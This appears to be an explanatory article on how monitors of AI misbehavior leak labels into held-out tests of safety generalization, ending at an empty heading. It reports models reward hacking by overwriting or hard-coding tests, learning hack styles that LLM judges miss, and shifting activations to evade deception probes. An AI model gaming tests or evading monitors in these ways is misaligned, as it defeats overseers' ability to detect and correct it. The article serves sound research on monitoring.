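# How misbehavior monitors leak labels into held-out tests of safety generalization

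## What is a held-out test of safety generalization, and how can labels leak into it?

A held-out test of safety generalization checks whether a method for reducing misbehavior in an AI model also reduces kinds of misbehavior for which the method received no labels. A label marks a single example as bad. The experimenter supplies labels for one or more kinds of misbehavior, the seen classes, and withholds them for another, the held-out class. If the trained model then commits less of both, the experimenter has some evidence that the method generalizes. Label leakage is any route by which information marking the held-out class as misbehavior reaches the training, the detector or the choice of model. Leakage weakens the evidence because it can make a method appear to generalize when it does not.

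Many of these tests concern reward hacking. Developers often train a model on a score that stands in for what they want, such as using unit tests to measure whether code works. A reward hack earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that models increasingly cheat on tests and that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit.

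### Why developers hold out a class

Developers can label only the misbehavior they know about. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, point out that a model that keeps changing through training may develop failures that earlier versions lacked. If a developer waits for a failure before building a detector, the failure can go unnoticed for a time and shape later updates. Developers therefore want a method developed on known hacks that also works on unknown ones.

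Methods do sometimes carry over. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that mitigation trained on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) also cut the length of padded answers from 347 to 178 tokens and the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a failure. On realistic chat and agent evaluations, training a model on documents about well-behaved AI led to much the same alignment scores as training it on documents about badly behaved AI. Because the outcome varies, researchers have to measure it, using a held-out class of misbehavior as a stand-in for misbehavior that nobody has noticed yet.

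EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows the basic design of a held-out test, though it studied how hacking spreads rather than how to stop it. The researchers fine-tuned models on some types of exploit and then tested them on 13 types absent from training. Two of the models found about 35% of the new exploits when prompted to look for them.

The experimenter must be able to recognize the held-out class to count it, so labels for this stand-in always exist somewhere in the project.

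### A coding task with three hacks

Take a hypothetical developer who trains a model to solve programming problems. Each prompt contains a problem and a file of tests, and the model earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass. Three hacks are possible:

- A: overwrite the tests, so that they pass whatever the code does.
- B: hard-code the expected answers, so that the code returns the values the tests look for and computes nothing.
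- C: change the problem, by swapping the given inputs for easier ones and solving those.

The developer knows about A and writes a monitor for it. C is the held-out class.

Each hack has a real counterpart. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a small language model learned to write its own version of the function that graded its code. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, counts a solution as a hack if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed values. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a number puzzle in which a model can replace the numbers it was given and solve an easier puzzle.

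### Monitors and their errors

A monitor reads a model's outputs or its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, and flags suspected misbehavior. The developer's monitor for A could be a few lines of code that search each response for a redefined test function. It could also be an LLM judge, which is a second language model that reads the response and returns a suspicion score, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Judges and probes return scores, so the developer also picks a threshold above which a score becomes a flag.

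The monitor's recall is the share of responses containing A that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of responses without A that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a response raises both rates. Wong and colleagues applied a probe trained on examples of deception to their coding task. With a high threshold, it caught 13% of the hacks and flagged 0.8% of the other responses. With a low threshold, it caught 88% and flagged 39.7%. They had chosen the low threshold because it gave a false positive rate of 10% on the probe's own data. The rate was nearly four times as high on coding responses, so a false positive rate measured on one set of examples does not reliably predict the rate on another.

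Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported an AUROC of 0.96 for the best monitors of reward hacking in its collection of agent transcripts. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many bad examples at a low false positive rate. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits by coding agents, a judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92 when the researchers removed the agents' commentary, leaving only actions and results. Its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 82% to 44%.

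All of these figures average over many kinds of response. The relevant number for leakage is the flag rate on a class, which is the share of examples of that class that the monitor flags. A monitor for A might have a false positive rate of 2% and still flag most examples of C, if C is rare among the responses that contain no A.

### How a flag changes an update

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which reward hacks arise, works by comparison. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training program scores each one and subtracts the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage. An update to the parameters then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (GRPO, the algorithm in both Wong and colleagues and Ward and colleagues, also divides by the spread of scores in the group, which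 leaves the signs alone.)

A developer can use flags in this process in several ways. A reward penalty lowers the reward of a flagged response. Screening drops the flagged response, so it doesn't count toward the average or contribute to the update. The table shows an example with a group of four responses and a penalty of 1 for each flag.

| Response | Reward | Advantage without a monitor | Penalty on A | Penalty on A and C | Screening of A and C |
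|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Hack A | 1 | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | none |
| Hack C | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | none |

Without a monitor, training pushes the model toward each hack as strongly as toward the honest solution. A penalty on A alone doubles the push toward C, because A's lower reward pulls the average down. Ward and colleagues saw a similar shift in their number puzzle. Their monitor flagged only responses that replaced the test with a trivial one. Under a reward penalty, the model stopped using that hack entirely, but about 26% of its responses came to delete the test's rule that each number may appear only once.

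If the monitor also flags the C response, C's advantage falls from +0.50 to −0.25, and the same update discourages both A and C. Screening has a weaker effect because it stops training from reinforcing C but doesn't discourage it.

Gradient routing, the method that Ward and colleagues propose, sends the updates from flagged responses to a set of added parameters and leaves the reward unchanged. A flag on C still has an effect, because it directs what the model learns from C into the added parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

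### A flag on C is a label, mistaken or not

Whether a flag on C is an error depends on the monitor's job. The flag is correct if the job is to catch misbehavior, but a false positive if the job is to catch only A. In both cases C has a label and the update in the table is the same, because the update depends on the flag and not on the reason for it.

An experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows how far a monitor's flags can depart from its instructions. An agent had to check a set of delivery orders, and its visible score was the fraction of orders in its chosen scope that it had marked complete. Kezendirane gave the monitors one of two main prompts. The narrow prompt defined manipulation as exactly two actions and explicitly excluded all others. The broad prompt covered any action that raises the visible score without real progress. Neither prompt named the held-out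 exploit, scope padding, in which the agent adds orders from outside the task and completes them to raise the fraction.

Given the narrow prompt and the agent's full action log, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) flagged all five padding episodes and none of 30 honest ones. In a replication, it flagged all 25 new padding episodes and none of 25 honest look-alikes. Every explanation it gave for these flags described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders. The flags were errors under the wording of the narrow prompt, but someone looking for manipulation would count them as correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the more capable monitor, flagged no padding, even under the broad prompt, where a flag would have been correct.

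The episodes were scripted, and Kezendirane did not train an agent on the flags. But a developer who had trained with the small monitor would have labeled every example of padding, and could still have truthfully reported that the monitor's prompt excluded padding. A prompt's wording is therefore weak evidence about which classes went unlabeled, and one has to count the flags to find out.

Leaving a hack's name out of the judge's prompt does even less to prevent leakage when the prompt is general. Wong and colleagues gave their judge a generic description of reward hacking that didn't mention the test-overwriting loophole. They wanted the judge to catch the hacks anyway, and it caught 67% of them on a benchmark before training. With a judge like that, the hypothetical developer could be labeling A, B and C from the start.

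### Three claims that look alike

"The method generalizes" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the method works on new examples of a seen class. For example, the developer labels A on some programming problems, and the model stops overwriting tests on other problems as well. Ward and colleagues ran this kind of test when they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on agent transcripts from *Terminal Wrench*. They labeled a random 20% of the transcripts that contained hacks and evaluated the model on 99 tasks held out of training. The tasks were new, but the kinds of hack may not have been, because labels assigned at random cover all the common kinds.

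A monitor built before a model misbehaves can also leak labels into a held-out test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained theirs on exploits and honest solutions written by a separate language model, and it later identified the hacking passages in another model's responses with an AUROC of 0.995. The behavior was new to the monitored model, but the monitor's training data already included labeled examples of it, and the paper describes the target as an anticipated failure.

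A stronger claim is that the method works on a class with few labels. In the running example, the monitor might occasionally catch B. Ward and colleagues tested sparse labels in six toy environments by cutting the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. Even at 10%, gradient routing often reduced hacking considerably.

The strongest claim, the one about C, is that the method works on a class with no labels. Ward and colleagues try to test this claim in their number-puzzle experiment. They built their monitor so that it detects every trivial test and no other hack, which rules out mistaken flags. They did not study LLM judges, whose errors are harder to pin down.

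Evidence that a method works with few labels is easily mistaken for evidence that it works with none. If flags on a tenth of a class are often sufficient, a monitor that accidentally flags a tenth of C may supply all the supervision the method needs. C would decline, but the experimenter would have learned nothing about unlabeled classes. A method that makes good use of accidental flags could still be useful, but only against misbehavior the monitor happens to flag, and no one knows in advance how often it will flag a failure nobody has thought of.

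### Routes for a leak

Machine learning researchers already know this problem as data leakage, where information that a model should not have reaches it before the test and inflates its results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of such errors from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. When they re-examined studies that predict civil wars, every paper that claimed complex models beat older statistical ones failed to reproduce because of leakage errors that could not have been found by reading the papers.

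Labels can leak into tests of safety generalization even when the monitor is accurate. Flags usually apply to a whole response, and one response can contain more than one hack. Some of the cheating solutions in Wong and colleagues' work both replaced the grading function and hard-coded the answers to a few test cases. A monitor that detected A perfectly would have labeled B in those responses too. Labels can also leak through text written by a teacher model, whose outputs the developer uses to train another model, or through decisions the experimenter makes after training. Each kind of leak needs its own remedy, such as counting flags on C or choosing models using only figures that a developer without labels for C could see.

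| Route | How C can receive a label |
|---|---|
| Mistaken flags | The monitor written for A also flags responses that contain only C. |
| Co-occurring hacks | A response contains both A and C, and the flag for A covers all of it. |
| Earlier exposure | The model met C, marked as cheating, before the experiment began. |
| Teacher data | A teacher that already treats C as cheating writes or selects the training examples. |
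| Shared detectors | The detector in training and the detector in the test share a model, a prompt or data that covers C. |
| Choosing models by test results | The experimenter trains several versions and keeps the one that commits C least. |

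## How much supervision can a monitor's mistaken flags pass to a held-out class?

Of all the routes for a leak, mistaken flags are the easiest to put a number on. Suppose the hypothetical developer runs the monitor for A on every response the model writes during training. At each step, some responses contain C and no A, and the monitor flags a fraction of them. Adding up the steps gives the number of labels that C should receive by mistake:

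expected flags on C = sum over all steps of (responses sampled × share that are C × flag rate on C)

Wong and colleagues sampled 256 responses a step for 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. If 20% of the responses in a run of that size are C, there are 20,480 of them. A monitor that flags only 5% of those flags 1,024.

In practice, C's share of responses and the flag rate both change during training. If early flags stop C from spreading, the model writes few examples of C for the monitor to flag later, so the total stays low. Suppose C stays at 0.1% of responses and the monitor flags half of them. The total is only about 51 flags, even though C was heavily supervised from the start. A count of flags is therefore hard to interpret without the flag rate.

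### The signal is the difference between two flag rates

Only some of the flags on C teach the model something about C. If the monitor also flags 1% of responses without any hack, it would have flagged about 205 of the 20,480 C responses even if it could not tell them from clean ones. The other 819 flags are the useful signal.

The same subtraction appears in the reward. Call the flag rate on C *f*, the flag rate on clean responses *g*, and the penalty for each flag *k*. On average, a C response loses *k* × *f* and a clean response loses *k* × *g*. Compared with clean responses, C has an expected disadvantage of:

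*k* × (*f* − *g*)

Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, doesn't change this gap because it shifts both kinds of response equally. With a penalty of 1 and the rates above, the gap is 0.04.

If *f* and *g* are equal, the gap is zero no matter how many responses in C the monitor flags. A monitor that flagged half of all responses at random would flag 10,240 in C and leak nothing about C. If *g* is larger than *f*, the penalty favors C over honest work.

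Screening depends on the same comparison. In the example, it removes 5% of C responses and 1% of clean responses from training, so C keeps about 96% of its weight relative to clean responses.

### One false positive rate can hide very different leaks

A developer cannot calculate *f* − *g* from the monitor's false positive rate, because that rate averages over all responses without A. The table compares four monitors with the same overall false positive rate of 1.8%. It uses the run above and assumes that every response other than C is clean.

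| Flag rate on C | Flag rate on clean responses | Flags on C | Flags on C beyond the clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25% | 0 | −461 |
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 369 | 0 |
| 5% | 1% | 1,024 | +819 |
| 9% | 0% | 1,843 | +1,843 |

Each monitor makes 1,843 mistakes. The top-row monitor makes all of its mistakes on honest work, so a penalty would favor C, while the bottom-row monitor makes all of its mistakes on C.

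The flag rate on C cannot exceed the overall rate divided by C's share of the responses, which here is 1.8% divided by 20%, or 9%. But if C makes up less than 1.8% of the examples on which the developer tests the monitor, the overall rate no longer limits the flag rate on C. If those examples include no C, the overall rate measures only *g*.

Real monitors can flag different classes at very different rates. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, mostly under prompts that encouraged shortcuts. One of its monitors was the same model, prompted to judge whether a submission took a shortcut. The prompt gave two examples of shortcuts: using the expected outputs of the visible tests, and editing the test file so that it checks less.

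At a false positive rate of 1%, this monitor caught 68% of all shortcuts. It caught 99% of the shortcuts that passed tests the agent could not edit, but only 6% of the shortcuts on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Nearly all the shortcuts on those problems involved test edits, which the prompt had named along with the other kind of shortcut.

Leaving a class out of a monitor's training data does not bring *f* down to *g* either. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on families of shortcut that the detectors had not been trained on, and found an AUROC of 0.99 for shortcuts in the solution code and 0.76 to 0.82 for tampering with tests. An AUROC above 0.5 means that, averaged over thresholds, the detector flags the omitted family more often than honest work. A developer who used one of these detectors in training would probably leak labels to the omitted family.

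### Error rates of real monitors

METR built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, to measure how well monitors work. The transcripts have labels for reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and several other behaviors. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

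At a 5% rate, a monitor would flag 5,120 of 102,400 clean responses. That rate is *g*, because METR's main results compare each behavior only with benign transcripts. METR was less interested in whether a monitor can distinguish between kinds of misbehavior, and it left that harder task to an appendix. MALT labels hard-coded solutions separately from reward hacking. The main results therefore don't include how often a monitor for reward hacking flags a hard-coded solution, which is the number that matters most to a developer who holds out hard-coding.

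In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) report a lower false positive rate on a simpler task. They gave coding agents 154 contest problems and test files that the agents could read and edit. Across 308 submissions from two agents, a GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the legitimate ones and missed two of the 12 hacks (16.7%), a sample too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. People only spot-checked the submissions that no automated check had picked out, so the judge may also have missed hacks that nobody found.

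Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with those from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, where the monitor had the same miss rate and a false positive rate of 4.6%. They suggest that the false positive rates differ because METR's tasks were more complex or because its prompt did not set aside heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution works on many of the tests without solving the problem in general, for example by using brute force on small inputs and returning 0 for every large one.

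The GPT-5 judge marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as reward hacks, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included. Its answer had separate fields for reward hacks and heuristic solutions. If heuristic solutions are the held-out class, two developers who report the same judge and prompt could therefore label very different shares of it. Penalizing a mark in either field would label most of the class, while penalizing only marks in the reward-hack field would label little of it.

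### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues tested what a monitor's errors do during training. In their coding task, Qwen3-4B answered LeetCode problems without writing out its reasoning. A response earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The prompt mentioned run_tests(), the grading function that the model learned to replace with its own.

Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model's answers degenerated until it solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

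To separate the amount of error from its pattern, they simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping some of the true labels at random. They also trained the model against two real monitors, the deception probe and an LLM judge (Qwen3 235B), with a penalty of 3.0 points for each flag.

The table applies the formula to all five monitors. Wong and colleagues calculated the two rewards for the 90% monitor, assuming that an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The other rows use the same arithmetic. The flag rates for the real monitors come from tests run before training.

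| Monitor | Flag rate on hacks | Flag rate on other responses | Difference, in points | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
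| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| LLM judge | 67% | 3.5% | 64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The 50% monitor flags half of all hacks, but a hack still earns 1.95 points more than honest work, the same margin as with no monitor.

The table also shows how large a leak must be to change which behavior scores higher. With a penalty of 3.0, canceling a lead of 1.95 points takes a leak of 65 percentage points. The worked example's leak of 4 percentage points would reduce the lead by only 0.12, so on a task this hard, the penalty probably wouldn't stop C.

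On easier tasks, a smaller difference is enough to cancel the gain from hacking. If the model solved 95% of its problems honestly, a hack would gain only 0.15 points on average, and a difference of 5 percentage points would cancel that. Wong and colleagues saw less hacking on easier problems. When they raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%, six of the ten unmonitored runs hacked instead of all ten.

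The effect of a leak also depends on the method. In Ward and colleagues' tests, gradient routing often worked with only a tenth of the detectable hacks flagged, so a leak too small to matter under a penalty might still matter under gradient routing.

By the formula, the judge should have worked better than the 70% simulated monitor. The judge had higher accuracy and a larger difference between flag rates. But both the 70% and 90% simulated monitors matched or beat the real monitors at suppressing hacks and preserving performance. Most runs against the probe and the judge still ended in hacking.

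Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern in the real monitors' errors. The model can't exploit random mistakes, but if a judge tends to miss a particular style of hack, training rewards that style. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge. The share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss a hack. In runs with the probe, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and only later shifted its activations to lower the probe's score.

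A flag rate measured before training is of limited use for predicting a leak, because the rate on the held-out class C averages over many ways of doing C, and training favors the ways that draw fewer flags. A leak might suppress the conspicuous versions of C while the others spread, which would lower the flag rate as training went on. To estimate the leak, a developer has to count flags on the responses the model produced at each training step.

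### When a false positive supervises a neighboring behavior

Wong and colleagues also tried a monitor that made no mistakes. It used the true labels to drop every reward hack from training, and hacking still emerged in four of the ten seeds.

The definition of a hack explains this. A response counted as a reward hack only if it overwrote the tests, passed its own version and failed the real tests. The monitor let through responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, which counted as correct, and responses that overwrote the tests but failed even their own version, which counted as attempts.

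Correct solutions that overwrote the tests earned full reward, so training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. A model that habitually overwrites the tests hacks whenever its solution is wrong. In the run that Wong and colleagues plot, responses that overwrote the tests without meeting the definition of hacking eventually made up most of those the monitor did not flag.

A less accurate monitor might have done better here. A flag on a correct solution that overwrites the tests is a false positive under the definition, but it stops training from reinforcing the overwriting. Wong and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and in later experiments they paired screening with a monitor that had a high false positive rate, so that it would remove many other attempts along with the hacks.

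They tried this pairing in two other environments but not in the coding task. In one, the model gave medical advice and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Lowering the probe's threshold raised its recall from 18% to 75% and its false positive rate from 10% to 48%. Together with screening and easier training questions, this cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could score well by inventing facts. There, the redesigned probe setup cut hacking by only 9 points, and screening made the result slightly worse. They removed the changes one at a time to measure what each contributed, but that does not separate the effect of flagging attempts from that of flagging full hacks.

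The coding result still matters for held-out tests. Suppose a developer treats successful hacks as the seen class and attempts as the held-out class. A monitor with a high false positive rate could flag most attempts, and each flag would count as an error. If attempts then declined, the developer might report that training against successful hacks had generalized to attempts, even though the monitor had been labeling attempts all along.

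Supervision can also pass to C from a neighboring class even if the monitor never flags C. If C shares a step, such as opening the test file, with a behavior the monitor flags, then discouraging that step also discourages C. The formula would give a leak of zero in this case because it counts only flags on C.

Jiang and colleagues found that labeling attempts rather than successes had a large effect. They trained each detector twice, once to recognize any shortcut in the final files and once to recognize only shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on all shortcuts ranked shortcuts above honest work with an AUROC of 0.96 to nearly 1.0. Detectors trained only on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65.

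Most detectors in the second group scored below 0.5, so they rated honest work as more suspicious than a typical shortcut. Using such a detector as a penalty could make *g* larger than *f* and push the model toward failed shortcuts.

Part of the gap might have come from a shortage of examples, since few test edits succeeded. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained both versions on 294 positive examples from the same problems. A detector that reads the agent's activations as it writes code had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained with labels for all shortcuts and 0.44 when trained with labels for successes. The gap was much smaller on problems where the agent could not edit the tests, so training on successes does not always cause a reversal.

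The dataset's first set of labels missed many failed attempts. Initially, an LLM judge examined only submissions that met a minimum length and either passed the visible tests or changed the test file. When Jiang and colleagues examined the groups that this rule had skipped, they found 8,413 more shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. Most were failed attempts, such as emptying the test file without writing a solution. Under the first set of labels, flagging one of these would have counted as a false positive.

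### What a stronger signal does

A developer can increase the effect of flags by raising the penalty, lowering the threshold for a flag, or scaling the penalty with the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues compared these choices by dividing the average penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps. Models hacked less in runs with a higher ratio (a correlation of −0.65). When penalties were small or rare, the model learned the hack without having to evade the monitor. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where hacking still increases the total reward if the difference in flag rates is small.

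The model still rarely hacked in those first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties fell on responses that were not hacks. The ratio therefore mostly measures false positives. This does not show that the false positives prevented the hacking, because the settings that produce more of them also make the penalties on later hacks larger or more frequent.

Strong penalties can damage a model in ways that look like success. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated. In the example they plot, nearly all the flagged responses were false positives, and the model avoided flags by writing short programs that made no attempt at the problem. In a run like that, C would fall to zero, along with every other behavior that involves trying to pass the tests.

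In another run, Wong and colleagues used the deception probe with a low threshold, and at first it flagged about 60% of responses. The model never hacked, so every flag was a false positive. Over 400 steps the flags fell to almost none, because the model's activations had shifted away from what the probe detects. When they then tested the probe on hacks from other runs, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. The mistaken flags had changed the model and made the probe worse at finding hacks. This was one run, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

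### The missing experiment

Early studies of gradient routing varied how many bad examples went unlabeled, but not how many good examples were labeled by mistake. Ward and colleagues' tests with sparse labels also varied missed detections. Mistaken flags matter because the developer later deletes what the model learned from flagged responses. A mistaken flag on honest work can therefore remove a skill, and one on C can remove the behavior that the test was supposed to leave unlabeled.

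Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors partly fill this gap, because flipping labels at random produces false positives as well as misses. But they used the monitors to set penalties rather than to route updates, and they had no held-out class. False positives and misses also rose together, and everything that was not a hack was equally likely to be flagged by mistake.

To fill this gap, a researcher could fix the flag rates on A and on clean responses, then raise the flag rate on C alone from 0% to 1%, 5% and 20%. The flag rate at which C begins to decline would show how much leakage a held-out test can tolerate. This threshold may differ for penalties, screening and gradient routing.

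## Can a class be unseen if the model met it before the experiment?

Counting flags covers only the labels that reach C during the experiment, but the model may have encountered C earlier. Developers usually start from a model that has already gone through pretraining, a long first stage of training on a huge collection of text or images. Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem in 2017 and could measure it because they had a complete list of the classes their networks had learned to recognize.

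### Animals that were not unseen

A zero-shot image classifier has to use descriptions to recognize kinds of objects that were absent from its training images. One popular test, AWA1, covers 50 kinds of animals and describes each with 85 attributes. The classifier learns from images of 40 of them and then has to identify the other 10.

Several of these classifiers work by matching two lists of numbers. A neural network turns an image *x* into a list θ(*x*), and the attributes of an animal *y* form another list, φ(*y*). The classifier scores how well they fit:

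score(*x*, *y*) = θ(*x*)ᵀ *W* φ(*y*)

*W* is a grid of weights that the classifier learns from the 40 training animals. Given a test image, the classifier picks whichever of the 10 test animals has the highest score.

Researchers kept the 10 test animals out of the data for *W*, but not out of the data for θ. The network that computes θ had already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) found that those 1,000 classes included six of the 10 test animals in AWA1, among them the leopard and the giant panda, and seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a smaller dataset. They argued that these classes were not unseen, because training the network is part of training the classifier.

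The network had learned from labeled photographs to give leopards similar numbers and other animals different ones. This left much less for *W* to learn, even though the network did not output the word "leopard" to the classifier.

The fix was to choose new test classes that are not among the 1,000. A longer version of the study, by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), compares accuracy on the old and corrected splits. The table shows results for three of its 13 methods on AWA1 and CUB. CUB is a dataset of bird species, and only one of its 50 test classes overlapped with ImageNet.

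| Method | AWA1, old split | AWA1, corrected | CUB, old split | CUB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6% | 53.0% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| ALE | 78.6% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| SJE | 76.7% | 65.6% | 55.3% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell sharply where the overlap was large but barely changed where it was small. The leak also helped some methods more than others. SAE, for example, dropped from first place to ninth on AWA1.

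The comparison has a weakness because a new split also changes which classes the classifier has to tell apart. On aPY, where more than half of the test classes overlapped, nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the corrected split. Some of the drop on AWA1 could therefore come from test animals that are harder to classify.

Xian and colleagues found another leak only by writing to the developers of a method called SYNC. For a test on types of scene, the developers had used a network trained on a photo collection other than ImageNet, and that collection contained some of the test scenes. SYNC scored 62.8% with that network and 59.1% with one trained on ImageNet.

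Other researchers soon adopted the corrected splits. Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, reported 85.81% on the old AWA1 split, but called such results inconclusive under the strictest definition of zero-shot learning.

### Classes that are merely similar

Removing exact matches may not be enough. In *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in video, where most networks learn from a labeled collection called Kinetics. To find test classes that resembled a Kinetics class, as well as those that shared its name, they compared the meanings of the class names and checked which Kinetics class a trained network predicted for each test video.

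The network labeled videos of "typing" as "using computer", so "typing" could not count as unseen. "Cricket shot" was also ruled out, because Kinetics has a "playing cricket" class. "Pizza tossing" could count as unseen, because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics videos of people making pizza. By this standard, 70 of the 101 classes in one popular dataset and 29 of the 51 in another overlapped with Kinetics.

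With the overlapping classes removed from the test, accuracy was up to 8.9 percentage points lower than on random splits of the same size. To test whether the remaining classes were simply harder, Gowda and colleagues repeated the comparison with hand-designed video features, which need no pretraining. The difference almost disappeared, which suggests that pretraining caused it. The AWA1 comparison alone could not establish this.

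### What a language model has already read

A language model's pretraining text comes with no list of the classes it covers, but it includes news, fiction and research about AI systems that cheat, deceive and evade monitors. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a filter to remove text about AI from a collection of 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filter flagged 9.3% of the text, but they designed it to remove too much rather than too little, so the true share may be lower.

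In the running example, the model has probably read about programmers who rig their tests (A) and students who answer an easier question than the one they were asked (C). Such text often includes a judgment, for instance that the student cheated, and this can serve as a label that the behavior is bad, even if no one planned to supply one.

Burns and colleagues described a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often outperformed the weaker ones. But the tasks included simple science questions, and similar questions were very likely in the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues called this "pretraining leakage" and warned that it could make their results too optimistic, because a future model's most important abilities might never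 appear in its training text and may then be harder to draw out.

They also ran a small test without this leak. AlexNet, an older image network with 56.6% accuracy, labeled ImageNet pictures. The student was a simple classifier built on DINO, a network that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%, so a student can outperform its supervisor without earlier labels for the task. However, DINO had still learned from images, so the test does not remove earlier exposure.

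### Training on documents about reward hacking

Text about a behavior can also change how often a model does it. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this for reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a language model write two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set (149.9 million tokens) described Claude as hacking whenever it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described it as never hacking. Both sets discussed reward hacking without showing examples, and they used related words about equally often.

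They then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to hack.

| Model | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models did not fit the pattern. The "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking in one, and the "never hacks" documents did not reduce it in the other.

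Hu and colleagues also gave Haiku coding problems in which it could overwrite the test function (hack A in the running example). They first used a short round of reinforcement learning to teach it only the answer format. Haiku tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases after training on the "always hacks" documents, 0.02% without any documents, and 0.01% after the "never hacks" documents. These rates are tiny, but only the model trained on the "always hacks" documents ever succeeded.

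Hu and colleagues found that more realistic training largely removed the worst effects. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample conversations, or reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both reduced test overwriting to zero or nearly zero and eliminated the increase in deceptive behavior, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning in one variant. Some milder effects remained, including changes in how often the model agreed with a user's politics. The effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

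In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models until they showed very little reasoning about how to earn reward, then trained them in an environment that rewarded hacks. All of the models hacked more, but those that had been trained on the "always hacks" documents before fine-tuning reasoned about reward much more often than the others. A developer who tests a model just before an experiment could therefore miss effects of earlier training documents that appear once the new training starts.

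Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary. They noted that they used an unusually large volume of documents and placed them all at the end of pretraining, which should make the effects stronger than those of ordinary text.

### Changing the pretraining text itself

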